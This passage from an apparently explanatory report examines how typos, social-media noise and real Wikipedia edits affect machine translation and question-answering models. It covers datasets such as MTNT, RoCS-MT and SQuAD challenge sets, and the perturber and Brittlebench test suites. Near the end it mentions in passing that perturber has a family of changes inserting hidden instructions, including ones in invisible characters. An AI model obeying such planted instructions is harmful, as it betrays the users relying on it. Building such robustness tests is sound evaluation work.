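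On the posts themselves, OPUS scored 77.51, NLLB 79.20, Tower 80.65 and GPT-3.5 81.33. The slopes for swapped letters predict this order, but so do the clean scores, so for English to French a developer would have ranked the models correctly without adding any noise. OPUS trailed GPT-3.5 by 3.8 points, 2.7 more than on clean text. If the estimate above is right, misspellings would account for about half of that increase, and the rest presumably comes from slang, unfamiliar topics and other differences between Reddit and FLORES. MTNT has no cleaned versions of the posts, so it cannot be used to check this split.

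From French to English, the typos were a misleading guide to how the two middle models, NLLB and Tower, would compare on social media text. NLLB was more robust than Tower to three of the four typing errors. For swapped letters, its slope was −20.75 and Tower's was −27.64. But on French Reddit posts, Tower scored 82.80 and NLLB 80.70. Tower's clean score was only 0.4 points higher, so its advantage on Reddit must come mostly from something that neither the clean test nor the typos measured.

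### Cleaned tweets without translations

To test models on noisy text that has a clean counterpart, Peters and Martins used MultiLexNorm, a dataset of social media posts, mostly tweets, that annotators had corrected word by word. About 6.9% of the words in its 1,967 English sentences are noisy, three times the rate of misspellings in MTNT. MultiLexNorm does not include the reference translations that COMET and BLEU use.

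Peters and Martins got around this in two ways. One was to translate both versions of each post and use the translation of the clean version as the reference for the noisy one. BLEU and COMET scores computed this way are called faux-BLEU and faux-COMET. They measure consistency, so they don't penalise a model that makes the same mistake in both translations.

The second way relies on quality estimation, in which a neural network judges a translation from the source alone. If *x_c* is the clean source, and *y_c* and *y_n* are the translations of the clean and noisy versions, the loss is

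$$\Delta QE = QE(x_c, y_c) - QE(x_c, y_n).$$

As before, the scorer uses only the clean source. The resulting measure is close to the robustness drop defined at the start of the report, but it uses an estimate instead of a comparison with a human translation. For English to German, the middle columns below show the predictions calculated from the slopes and the noise rate.

| Model | Predicted loss, swapped letters | Predicted loss, most harmful typing error | Quality-estimation difference |
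|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 5.1 | 5.1 | 6.54 |
| NLLB | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.73 |
| Tower | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.15 |

The predictions are in COMET points and the differences are in points of a related score, COMETKiwi, so only large mismatches are meaningful. The predictions from swapped letters rank the models correctly, while those from the most harmful error reverse NLLB and Tower. Both give roughly the right loss for OPUS, but GPT-3.5 lost twice as much as even the most harmful typing error predicts. A likely reason is that swapping two letters hardly affects it, while many of the words that annotators correct in tweets are abbreviations and slang, which a model can handle only if it has learned them. OPUS still lost nearly six times as much as GPT-3.5, a substantial difference in quality, though the ratio is much smaller than the nineteen to one of the German slopes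 for swapped letters. The gap between old and new models therefore depends heavily on how noisy the text is, and it is considerably larger for tweets than it would be for the misspellings in Reddit posts.

The two middle models swapped ranks again when the source was German. NLLB was more robust than Tower to all four typing errors, but Tower had the smaller quality-estimation difference on real German posts, at 2.18 against 2.70. This result rests on only 583 sentences, and NLLB scored higher on faux-BLEU, at 75.8 against 74.6. Peters and Martins suggest that NLLB preserves the wording of its translation, while Tower preserves the meaning. Faux-BLEU penalises a model for rewording its translation in response to a typo, even when the meaning is unchanged, so the quality estimate is probably the better guide here.

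### Correcting the source first

Peters and Martins tried two programs that correct the English source before translation. JamSpell is a fast spellchecker that looks at three words at a time. The other is a 1.2-billion-parameter version of the language model mT5, trained to correct misspelled sentences. It raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points on heavily corrupted text. Correction helped NLLB and Tower less, and it made GPT-3.5's translations slightly worse.

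On MTNT, both correctors lowered the score of every model by at least a point:

| English to French, MTNT | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 77.51 | 79.20 | 80.65 | 81.33 |
| Corrected with JamSpell | 76.42 | 78.09 | 79.17 | 79.68 |
| Corrected with mT5 | 76.41 | 77.88 | 79.34 | 80.16 |
| Best of the three for each sentence | 78.65 | 80.11 | 81.59 | 82.16 |
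| Further training on MTNT | 79.37 | 80.85 | | |

The rate calculation explains why correcting the spelling could help so little. If misspellings lower OPUS's score by about 1.5 points, a perfect spellchecker could recover no more than that, and for GPT-3.5 the limit is about 0.1 points. Any harm the corrector does to correctly spelled words easily outweighs gains this small.

Testing the correctors on clean FLORES sentences would not have revealed this harm. The mT5 corrector never lowered scores on those sentences by more than 0.11 points, and JamSpell never by more than half a point. Both correctors were trained on other kinds of text, and Reddit is full of correct words that they treat as errors. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (2019) lists "downvote", acronyms such as TIL ("Today I Learned") and the names of celebrities among the difficulties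 of MTNT. Edited sentences contain few words like "downvote" or TIL, so a check on clean text should use clean text from the same source as the noisy text.

With Tower as the translator, the mT5 corrector improved 29.2% of the translations and worsened 34.5%, while the more cautious JamSpell improved 9.4% and worsened 23.8%. Always picking the best of the three translations, as in the table's fourth row, would add about a point, but this requires the reference translation, and taking the highest of three scores produces some gain by luck alone. Further training on Reddit posts did better for both models that received it, and lifted OPUS slightly above the original NLLB, which is fourteen times its size.

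### Collections that have all three parts

At least four corpora already had a noisy source, a hand-cleaned source and a translation, though Peters and Martins knew of none. *PheMT* (2020) compared original and normalised sentences against the same reference, one kind of irregularity at a time. Normalising abbreviated nouns changed the BLEU scores of its five models by between −0.2 and +0.7. Náplava and colleagues had collected their Czech sentences by 2021, and a French-English set called PMUMT appeared that year. Bawden and Sagot's RoCS-MT appeared in December 2023, three months before Peters and Martins first posted their paper.

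RoCS-MT contains rather few ordinary typos, although its makers looked for difficult posts. They marked 345 of its 27,971 words (about 1.2%) as spelling errors. They also marked 566 words as phonetic spellings such as "wot", 329 as acronyms, 2,122 for unusual capitals and 2,500 for differences in punctuation, and a word can have several of these marks. The four typing errors of Peters and Martins imitate only a small part of this variation.

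Bawden and Sagot used the set to test the systems entered in the 2023 WMT translation competition. The table shows COMET scores for English-to-German translation, multiplied by 100. The "Online" systems are commercial services whose names the organisers withheld.

| System | Cleaned source | Original source | Loss | Loss by quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.9 | 83.7 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
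| Online-B | 86.7 | 81.5 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Online-W | 89.2 | 80.9 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| NLLB | 83.7 | 78.3 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Online-M | 84.7 | 71.4 | 13.3 | 8.6 |

Natural noise can produce large gaps too, if there is enough of it. NLLB scored one point below Online-M on the cleaned sentences but seven points above it on the originals. Online-W was the best of the twelve systems on cleaned text but only third on the originals, so a developer who chose a service for social media by its score on clean text would have picked the wrong one.

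The losses are also larger than typos would suggest. Together, the marks for spelling errors, phonetic spellings, acronyms, truncated words, contractions, missing vowels and repeated letters cover at most 6.7% of the words. If each of these words hurt NLLB's score as much as a word with swapped letters does, the score would fall by 1.5 points, but Bawden and Sagot measured a fall of 5.4. Unusual capitals and punctuation must explain some of the difference, and the two studies may not have used the same version of NLLB. But as with GPT-3.5 on tweets, the evidence suggests that deliberately respelled words are harder to translate than words with two letters swapped.

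The last column offers a check on the method that Peters and Martins used for MultiLexNorm. For the twelve English-German systems, the loss by quality estimation was between half and about four fifths of the loss measured with human translations. Ranked by either loss, no system moved more than two places. Quality estimates thus seem good enough for comparing models, but they understate the loss, and the losses on MultiLexNorm would probably look larger against human references. (Bawden and Sagot scored each translation with both the raw and the cleaned source and kept the higher result, which may narrow the losses a little.)

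The published RoCS-MT results also leave out the difficulty of finding sentence boundaries, which a deployed translator would face. Bawden and Sagot split the posts into sentences by hand because Reddit writers often omit full stops. When they tried spaCy, a widely used program, it found 1,996 sentences in the cleaned text but only 1,660 in the original. They also released the version split by spaCy but did not analyse its translations, so the published losses apply only to text split by hand.

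### What the hand work costs and covers

Such a collection is expensive to build because of the labour involved. For RoCS-MT, the researcher who cleaned the sentences had to consult people who knew about topics such as video games, and wrote notes for the translators. The translators then produced at least 9,610 sentence translations, and wrote two Ukrainian versions where the speaker's gender changed the sentence. The resulting collection covers one source language and one website, and contains no posts that mix languages or deal with sensitive topics.

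In *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Supryadi, Pan and Xiong (2024) collected 25,973 Indonesian tweets and filtered them down to 1,001. They marked each tweet for ten types of noise, from typos to dialect and emoji, and had language experts translate the tweets into Chinese. They also marked by hand the errors in about 4,000 translations produced by four NLLB models. But they did not write cleaned versions of the tweets, so their set is not a counterexample to the statement by Peters and Martins.

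Supryadi and colleagues used a quality score that starts at 100 and falls with every error, and the largest NLLB model scored only 12.17. Indonesian to Chinese may be a difficult pair for NLLB even without noise, and it is impossible to tell how much of the failure is due to noise without a score on cleaned tweets.

Supryadi and colleagues attribute most accuracy and fluency errors to slang and faulty grammar, but their noise-type labels don't establish the cause. In the largest model's output, they counted 352 mistranslations in tweets with grammatical errors and 76 in tweets with typos. Grammatical errors were the most common type, occurring in 647 of the 1,001 tweets, so many mistranslations would appear in those tweets even if the grammatical errors caused none. Most tweets also contain several types of noise. Correcting one type at a time, as *PheMT* does, would separate their effects.

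The hand-marked errors exposed a weakness in the automatic scores. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters, trained to imitate a larger model, had a lower BLEU score than a similar model with 600 million (10.96 against 11.43), but did better by the human count (5.54 against 2.21).

### What counts as a correct translation

A sentence with synthetic typos has an obvious correct translation, because nobody wants a translator to reproduce the typos. Social media text also contains irregularities that the writer intended. The French "ouiii", for example, could be translated as "yes" or "yesss", depending on what the translation is for.

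Nishimwe and colleagues compared how the translation guidelines for four collections of user-written text handle twelve kinds of irregularity. All four sets of guidelines require translators to correct spelling and grammar, but they differ on repeated letters, capitals, abbreviations and acronyms. RoCS-MT normalises nearly everything, while PFSMB, a French-English collection, preserves as much of the style as possible, and their guidelines agree on only five of the twelve points. Nishimwe and colleagues left out MTNT because its creators published no such guidelines, so a model's score on MTNT partly reflects an unknown preference of its translators. Other researchers have since used GPT-4 to remove the noise from MTNT's translations, which makes the references more uniform, but MTNT still has no cleaned versions of its source posts.

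The preprint tested three language models from 2024 with seven to nine billion parameters, alongside NLLB. Without special instructions, a newer version of Tower had the highest COMET score of the three language models on every collection except RoCS-MT, where its translations were more formal and Google's Gemma 2 scored higher. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 scored above NLLB on every collection except MMTC, where NLLB led the language models by up to ten points. Many MMTC posts are tweets that begin with a list of usernames, which the translators were told to copy, so NLLB's lead there is probably weak evidence of how well the models understand informal French.

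The published version, *When the Gold Standard Isn't Necessarily Standard* (2026), adds three language models, including IBM's Granite 4.1 from 2026, bringing the total to six. The six models' scores were highly sensitive to style instructions and rose when the prompt followed the rules that the collection's translators had used. Changing one paragraph of the prompt can therefore change how current models rank on user-written text. All six are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger models may follow such rules more closely.

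This sensitivity also affects the robustness drop. Any model will translate a cleaned sentence into standard language, which matches the standard references in RoCS-MT. But a capable model may carry over the style of the original, as GPT-4 did when it turned "moooorrreeee" into "viiiieeeel", a stretched form of the German "viel". It then loses points for a translation that a reader might well prefer. Testers who use RoCS-MT with a current model can avoid counting this as a failure by telling the model to write standard language for both versions. The posts and their translations have been public since 2023, so a newer model may also have seen them in training, a possibility that Bawden and Sagot raised for GPT-4 and the English posts.

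## Real Wikipedia edits as test noise for question answering

Volunteers constantly rewrite Wikipedia's articles, and the site stores every version. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, used this archive to test question answering systems without generating any noise. They replaced a benchmark passage with a later version of the same paragraph and kept the question and its answer. Belinkov and Bisk had taken single misspelled words from edit histories and inserted them into other text, whereas here each change stays in the paragraph where an editor made it. (This is not the team that recorded HeySQuAD, although both are "Wu and colleagues" for short.)

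The loss depends heavily on which questions the test includes. Nearly all models lost less than 2% of their score on SQuAD questions with a usable edit, but language models lost between 4.4% and 28.28% on questions that other models had already failed.

### From an edit history to a test set

Wu and colleagues downloaded the full history of each English Wikipedia article that a benchmark draws on, stripped the formatting and compared each version with the one before it. Whenever an edit changed a paragraph, they stored the text before and after if both were longer than 500 characters. They then searched the "before" texts for exact copies of the benchmark's passages. Each match pairs a benchmark passage with the same paragraph one edit later.

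They kept a pair only if the edited text still contained every accepted answer to at least one of the passage's questions. They used these pairs to build two test sets with the same questions, one with the original passages and one with the edited ones.

Finding the answer string in an edited passage does not guarantee that the label is still correct. For example, a date may remain in one sentence after an editor has deleted the sentence that made it the answer. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage cannot answer, and an edit may supply the missing fact. Yes-or-no questions have no answer string to search for.

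When a passage matched several edits, Wu and colleagues picked one at random, which probably brings in a good deal of vandalism. The same wording can precede two different edits only if somebody restored it in between, so other editors must have undone all of these edits except possibly the last. Researchers who study how articles develop often want to exclude reverted edits. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset of changes to French Wikipedia, drops them before comparing versions, to keep vandalism out of the data. Wu and colleagues keep them to draw attention to their effect on models.

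### Small losses on the full sets

Wu and colleagues first tested sixteen encoder models (BERT and its relatives), which mark the answer in the passage instead of writing one. Relative to each model's F1 score on the original passages, the edits lowered F1 by 0.21% to 1.0% on SQuAD 1.1 and by 0.41% to 1.52% on SQuAD 2.0. The largest loss in any category was 3.06%, for one version of ALBERT on the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0.

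Ten of the sixteen models did slightly better on the unanswerable questions after the edits. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, gained 1.71% on these questions and lost 2.76% on the answerable ones, probably because the edits made it more likely to predict that the passage contains no answer.

Edits can change many answers while lowering the average score only slightly, because they also turn some wrong answers into right ones. In SQuAD 2.0, Wu and colleagues found 384 cases in which at least one of the sixteen models went from right to wrong, and 85 pairs of passages on which at least two models went from wrong to right. These changes offset each other in the averages, which therefore understate how often users would receive a new wrong answer.

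The study also applied the procedure to four other benchmarks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, all eleven language models lost between 3.05% and 5.25%. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several passages, no model lost more than 2.36%. Results varied more on DROP, which involves counting and arithmetic, and on TyDi QA, ranging from a loss of almost 10% to a gain of about 3%. The preprint, *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025), gave an average loss of 22.24% on DROP. The published figures average about 3.4%, so the later version is the one to cite.

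### Challenge sets made from failures

The much larger losses come from two challenge sets. Wu and colleagues built them by keeping only the questions that at least one encoder model answered correctly from one version of a passage but not from the other. This left 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0. They used these to test Flan-T5 (an older instruction-trained model) and 22 language models. A language model's answer counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer.

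GPT-4o's accuracy on the SQuAD 1.1 challenge set fell from 93.16% to 85.90%, a net loss of 17 questions out of 234. Falcon-7B had the largest relative loss, 28.28%, on the SQuAD 2.0 set. Its accuracy fell by about nine points, from 32.81% to 23.53%, which is a large relative drop because the model answered few questions correctly to begin with.

The preprint includes results for some of the same models on the full sets, so readers can see the effect of the selection. The table gives the percentage change in each model's score.

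| Model | SQuAD 1.1, full set | SQuAD 1.1, challenge set | SQuAD 2.0, full set | SQuAD 2.0, challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.38 | −15.61 | +0.39 | −9.59 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.39 | −13.20 | −1.28 | −6.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.89 | −8.62 | −0.92 | −7.67 |
| Flan-T5-xl | −0.98 | −11.05 | −1.37 | −12.79 |
| Falcon-7B | −0.88 | −6.40 | −5.38 | −28.28 |

Selecting questions that a model gets wrong after an edit can produce a drop in accuracy even if the edits do no harm on average. Suppose edits change a model's answers to four questions in a hundred, two from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. Its accuracy over the hundred questions stays the same. If a tester keeps only the two questions that went from right to wrong, accuracy on those falls from 100% to zero. A different model will not fail on exactly the same questions, but its accuracy will also drop somewhat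 because models tend to fail on similar ones.

The two sets of results are compatible. Llama-3.1-8B answered 205 of the 234 questions correctly from the original passages and 173 from the edited ones, a net loss of 32. In a companion study without the 500-character minimum, *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025), the same researchers found usable edits for 3,920 SQuAD 1.1 questions. If the full set here is about that size, a net loss of 32 answers is about 0.8% of it, much closer to the measured 0.38% than to 15.61%.

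The search favoured failures in two further ways. When a passage had several edits, it kept the one that produced the most failed questions. It also counted failures for each pair of versions twice, once with the older text as the original and once with the newer, and used the order that produced more. Some of the "edited" passages are therefore older versions, and the drop in performance on them comes from undoing a revision.

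Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a similar kind of selection. They removed examples that were easy for one model from existing test sets and scored eighteen models on the rest. Most models scored 80% to 90% on one full set of sentence pairs, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking depended on which model was used for filtering, and models built on the same base as that one did especially badly. Human annotators had also disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining examples.

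The encoder models whose failures defined the challenge sets seem to be at a similar disadvantage. Wu and colleagues give scores on the SQuAD 2.0 challenge set for six of them, which lost between 15.75% and 26.71%. Every other model except Falcon-7B lost less than 14%.

The ranking by loss also changed between the two sets. Of the five models in the table, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B appear the most robust on the full SQuAD 1.1 set but lost the most on the challenge set. The differences on the full set are too small to rank the models reliably, so a developer could not safely choose a model from either column.

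A collection of failures is still useful for showing what goes wrong. But *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that selecting examples a model fails on can remove whatever that model handles well, even if the task requires it. A tester needs the full sets to estimate how often real edits cause failures.

### Which edits cause failures

An edit might make a question impossible to answer, in which case the model is not at fault. To check for this, Wu and colleagues gave people 210 of the SQuAD 2.0 cases in which a model had answered correctly with the original passage but wrongly with the edited one. Two people answered each question from the edited passage alone, and a third settled disagreements. They answered 86% correctly. Of the 29 they got wrong, 26 were questions with no answer in the passage, which people may also find hard with the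 original text.

Most of the failures are therefore real model errors. However, nobody answered the same questions from the original passages, so the check does not measure how much the edits affected people. On BoolQ, people answered only 72% of the sampled failures correctly. Wu and colleagues blame poor questions, such as "do you need a visa to visit oman", more than the edits. If so, some of BoolQ's fairly consistent losses come from questions whose stored answer was doubtful even before the edits.

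The type of edit did not predict failure. Annotators sorted the edits into eight types, based on a taxonomy that Yang, Halfaker and colleagues developed with Wikipedia editors in *Identifying Semantic Edit Intentions from Revisions in Wikipedia*. Copy editing (rephrasing or correcting language) and elaboration (adding content) were the most common. The mix of types was much the same whether models failed after the edit, succeeded on both versions or went from wrong to right. Some models even went from wrong to right after vandalism. The size of an edit in bytes also had almost no relationship with failure.

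Location mattered much more. Among answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the failures and 71.5% of the successes. Wu and colleagues deliberately sampled as many successes as failures, so these shares do not give the probability that an edit causes a failure. They do allow a comparison of the odds:

$$\frac{65.5/34.5}{28.5/71.5} \approx 4.8$$

The odds of failure were thus nearly five times as high when an editor had changed the answer sentence. The ratio may be smaller for ordinary questions, because a question counted as a success only if all sixteen models answered it correctly both times, which favours easy questions.

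In one example, a long sentence lists famous graduates of the University of Chicago, and the question asks which Goldman Sachs CEO studied there (Jon Corzine). An editor added more names, including Jon Winkelreid, a former chief operating officer of the bank. Corzine is still in the list, but GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B changed their answer to Winkelreid. The new name worked much like one of Jia and Liang's distractors, even though the editor had only extended a list.

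### Real edits compared with synthetic changes

Wu and colleagues also altered the passages with sixteen synthetic methods. Thirteen change letters or words at a rate of 30%, the default in the software library they used. The other three add a distracting sentence, paraphrase the passage or rewrite it in a different style. The table shows the percentage change in score on SQuAD 1.1, using the preprint's figure for Mistral-7B on real edits.

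| Change to the passage | DistilBERT | RoBERTa-large | DeBERTa-large | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real edit | −0.60 | −0.29 | −0.52 | +0.39 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | −2.05 | −1.09 | −0.51 | −1.10 |
| Inner letters swapped | −8.18 | −2.83 | −1.78 | −0.96 |
| Synonyms substituted | −9.78 | −5.11 | −3.95 | −4.75 |
| Whole passage paraphrased | −6.79 | −5.65 | −4.98 | −4.42 |
| Words split in two | −28.25 | −9.11 | −7.23 | −1.46 |
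| Distracting sentence added | −14.69 | −14.19 | −11.52 | −5.25 |

In Wu and colleagues' results for the full SQuAD 1.1 set, all sixteen synthetic methods harmed all sixteen encoder models more than real edits did, with one exception. DeBERTa-large lost 0.51% when neighbouring words were swapped and 0.52% from real edits. These results seem to conflict with their conclusion that natural and synthetic changes do not differ substantially in causing failures. A synthetic test would have overestimated the loss from an ordinary Wikipedia edit, often by a factor of ten or more. The synthetic methods' default rate of 30% is probably part of the reason, since many real edits change only a phrase.

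The synthetic tests also exaggerated the differences between models. Swapping inner letters lowered DistilBERT's score more than four times as much as DeBERTa-large's, but real edits lowered both scores by about the same amount. DeBERTa-large remains the better choice because it still scores higher, but its resistance to swapped letters gives it no visible advantage when editors revise a passage.

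Real edits appear to preserve labels better than synthetic noise. Of the questions that models got wrong after real edits, people answered 86% correctly. For the synthetic methods, the figure ranged from 28% to 74%, with an average of 57%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the synthetic failures came from GPT-3.5 and the natural ones from encoder models. A model's failures tend to include the questions with doubtful answers, and this tendency may differ between models. The lowest figure, 28%, is for added distractors, yet Jia and Liang's distractors lowered people's scores only slightly across all questions. People can therefore get a low score on a model's failures even when the noise seldom changes the correct answer.

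### Training on edits

To see whether training helps, Wu and colleagues collected 5,262 edited passages from the articles in SQuAD 1.1's training set and added them to the training data. These are the F1 scores of six encoder models on the SQuAD 1.1 challenge set:

| Model | Original passages, before | Original passages, after | Edited passages, before | Edited passages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
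| DistilBERT | 70.45 | 63.44 | 47.60 | 51.87 |
| BERT-large | 83.66 | 80.14 | 70.23 | 67.50 |
| SpanBERT-large | 88.20 | 86.60 | 74.77 | 76.05 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.21 | 87.15 | 79.47 | 76.53 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 89.64 | 90.93 | 78.77 | 81.07 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.50 | 91.84 | 78.48 | 81.53 |

Four models improved on the edited passages and two got worse. BERT-large became slightly more robust by the usual measure, with its relative loss falling from 16.05% to 15.77%, but it scored lower on both the original and the edited passages. DistilBERT's relative loss fell from 32.43% to 18.24%, but more than half of the narrowing between its two scores came from a lower score on the original passages. On the SQuAD 2.0 challenge set, all six models improved on the edited passages, by 1.5 to 4.5 points, while five got worse on the originals.

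The way the questions were selected could explain some of this improvement. The challenge sets contain questions that encoder models answered correctly from the original passage and incorrectly from the edited one. Retraining a model changes some of its answers at random. These changes tend to lower the score on the original passages, where the model was mostly right, and raise it on the edited ones. The results show this pattern in most cases. Wu and colleagues compared the retrained models with the earlier ones, but models retrained on the original data with a different random seed would be a better baseline.

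The most surprising result is that training on the thirteen synthetic changes to letters and words also helped with real edits, sometimes more than training on real edits did. Wu and colleagues contrast this with Belinkov and Bisk's finding that synthetic noise did not prepare translation models for human misspellings, a conclusion that Karpukhin and colleagues had already disputed. Any variation in the training text may make a model less dependent on exact wording. But the same caution applies here, because if retraining alone raises scores on the edited passages, synthetic noise would appear to help even if it taught the model nothing about edits. DistilBERT benefited most from training on noisy text, and the gains were smaller in larger models.

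### Showing edits in the prompt

For language models, Wu and colleagues tried a remedy that needed fewer resources. They put two pairs of examples in the prompt, each with an original and an altered passage, and tested twelve models on both challenge sets. One version of the prompt used real edits for the altered passages, and the other used synthetic ones.

The relative loss can give too favourable an impression, because it can shrink even when accuracy on the edited passages falls. With real edits as examples, the loss shrank in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and test set. For OLMo-7B on the SQuAD 1.1 set, it fell from 8.05% to 0.56%, but only because accuracy fell more on the original passages (from 90.17% to 76.50%) than on the edited ones (from 82.91% to 76.07%).

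Using real edits as examples in the prompt raised accuracy on the edited passages in just six of the 24 combinations, and synthetic edits also raised it in six. Both kinds of example raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model from 37.33% to more than 51% on the SQuAD 2.0 set, but lowered it by about eight points on the SQuAD 1.1 set. A developer would have no good reason to adopt either prompt without testing it on the model they plan to use.

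### What a Wikipedia edit represents

Wu and colleagues call the edits natural perturbations, but few of them are noise in the sense of errors or stray text. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on revision, separates surface edits, such as corrections of grammar and formatting, from edits that change the meaning by adding, verifying or simplifying information. Most edits of either kind are meant to improve the article, and apart from vandalism and editors' mistakes, the later passage is usually at least as good as the earlier one. The study by Wu and colleagues therefore tests whether an answer survives a change in correct text, which matters for any system that reads a live encyclopedia.

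Even for that purpose, a single edit is a mild test, since an article may go through hundreds of edits after a model is trained. In the companion study, Wu and colleagues tested larger changes on eight language models whose training text is public. They measured how closely each edited passage resembled the model's training text from the Wikipedia article of the same title. The models were generally less accurate on less similar passages, while people's accuracy did not consistently decline. On BoolQ, one 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 71.1% on the most similar passages and 12.5% on passages near the least similar end of the scale.

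The 12.5% is less alarming than it looks because Wu and colleagues had removed every question the model could answer without the passage, which was nearly half of BoolQ for this model. Without the passage, the model answered the remaining yes-or-no questions wrongly or not at all. If a passage doesn't help, the model's accuracy should therefore fall towards zero rather than towards the 50% expected from guessing.

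The models' training data may also distort the comparison between original and edited passages. SQuAD is an old and widely copied benchmark, so a language model may have been trained on the original passages together with their questions and answers. This would raise its score on the originals and exaggerate the harm done by an edit. If it had been trained on the edited passages too, the measured harm could be too small. In the companion study, at most 8.69% of the edited passages appeared word for word in the open models' training text, so this second problem is fairly minor for them. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this check on GPT-4o. None of the language models in the main study is newer than 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

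The method also works only for benchmarks whose passages come from Wikipedia. Lan and colleagues list revision histories of news articles, scientific papers and student essays that could serve the same purpose, but someone would have to write questions for those texts.

Testers who want natural noise could instead select edits from the same archive that only correct spelling or grammar, and treat the earlier text as noisy and the later text as clean. Each error would then be in the paragraph where a writer made it, the editor's correction would provide the clean version, and the same question and answer would work for both. Wu and colleagues' pipeline already finds such pairs, but it uses the corrected text as the perturbed version.

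## Ready-made noise catalogues for testing language models

Many tests of language models take their noise from software libraries. Wu and colleagues' synthetic tests, for example, used a library's default noise rate of 30%. Using a library saves work and lets everyone run the same code, but the results may still not be comparable. Two libraries may use the name "typos" for quite different edits, and two testers can run the same library at different settings.

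Tran (2026) tries to solve the naming problem with *perturber*, a program released in October 2026 with a catalogue of 68 changes to a text. The program takes a text, the name of one change, its parameters and a seed (the number that determines the random choices), and returns the changed text. The changes form 11 families. One is a control that leaves the text unchanged. Others alter words, characters, layout, conventions such as date formats, or the phrasing of whole sentences, and one inserts hidden instructions.

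The catalogue has three different entries for typos, which shows how vague the word is. "Typos" alters characters in words. "Realistic_typos" mixes keyboard slips with common misspellings, missing spaces and phonetic errors. "Typo_paraphrase" uses a language model to rewrite the text with human-looking mistakes.

Each entry also records whether the change is in scope, which requires that a real user could produce it and that it preserves the text's meaning. Eight changes, such as instructions written in invisible characters, are out of scope. The rule is broad enough to include replacing Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, which few people do by accident.

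Changes that don't rely on a language model always give the same output for the same text, parameters and seed. Testers can apply several in a row, but the order matters. Capitalising "hello world" and then joining the words gives "HelloWorld", while joining them first gives "Helloworld". The catalogue deliberately has no standard selection of changes, so testers choose their own. Two results for "typos" are comparable only if both testers used the same parameters and program version.

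### How perturber checks meaning

Tran had the language model Llama-3.3-70B compare 313 pairs of original and changed texts to check whether the changes preserve meaning. A model might label two texts equivalent just because they are nearly identical, so the check also measures edit distance, the share of the text that has changed.

The model labelled every pair from the layout, convention and padding families as having the same meaning, but only 74% of pairs with word-level changes. The average was 67% for all in-scope changes and 15% for out-of-scope changes. The check can therefore separate harmless changes from harmful ones, but it also rejected a third of the changes that the catalogue describes as preserving meaning.

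Tran explains some of the low scores by noting, for example, that an emotional appeal before a question alters the message and that people can still read words with substituted characters. However, no human readers took part, and all the pairs come from only six texts. The model also accepted at least one doubtful rewrite of "What is the capital of France", one that begins "Why did the capital of France" and can hardly be the same question.

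The check caught two defects in the program. Tran corrected them but does not describe them, so readers cannot tell whether they changed the meaning of the text, for example by deleting a "not", or were ordinary programming errors.

### What the Brittlebench figures measure

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied 15 changes to widely used benchmarks and tested eight language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Tran cites three of their results, all of which are easy to misread: accuracy fell by up to 12%, the ranking of two models reversed in 63% of cases, and input phrasing accounted for as much as half of the variance in performance.

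The 12% comes from an earlier version of the paper. The version of 23 October 2026 gives a maximum of about 21%, and two of its results are close to that. Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points, half its accuracy, when the program put five quotation marks before and after the text. Llama 3.3 70B lost 21.3 points on a programming test, averaged over all the changes. Much of that loss came from word-level noise, which the model copied into its code, so the code no longer ran.

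Both results are extremes. Typos lowered the eight models' average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks by 4.3 to 9.3 points when each word had a 50% chance of an error.

Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models on each benchmark before and after each change. The 63% is the share of cases in which the two rankings differed at all, not the share in which a given pair of models swapped places. Six models form 15 pairs, and a swap between two models with nearly equal scores is enough to change the ranking. With typos, the average rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 means an identical order. Swapping first place with second, third with fourth and fifth with sixth would give 0.83.

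The models' ranking is much more stable when the scores are averaged over the six benchmarks. When the prompt contained no example questions, none of the six kinds of word-level noise changed the ranking, but six of the other nine changes did. A developer choosing a model for users who mistype therefore has less reason to worry than the 63% suggests.

The claim about variance concerns individual answers rather than benchmark scores. Let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *m_i* be the share of the versions of question *i* that a model answers correctly. Then

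$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(m_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[m_i(1-m_i)\right].$$

The variance of *m_i* reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty. The other term reflects how often the model gets one version of a question right and another wrong. Romanou and colleagues report that this term makes up about half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

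Suppose a model answers 64% of the questions correctly in every version of the benchmark, 4% in none, and the remaining 32% in half of the versions. The total variance is 0.16, and the changes in phrasing account for 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08, exactly half. Yet the model could score 80% on every version. So when phrasing accounts for a high share of the variance, individual answers are unstable, but the overall score may not change.

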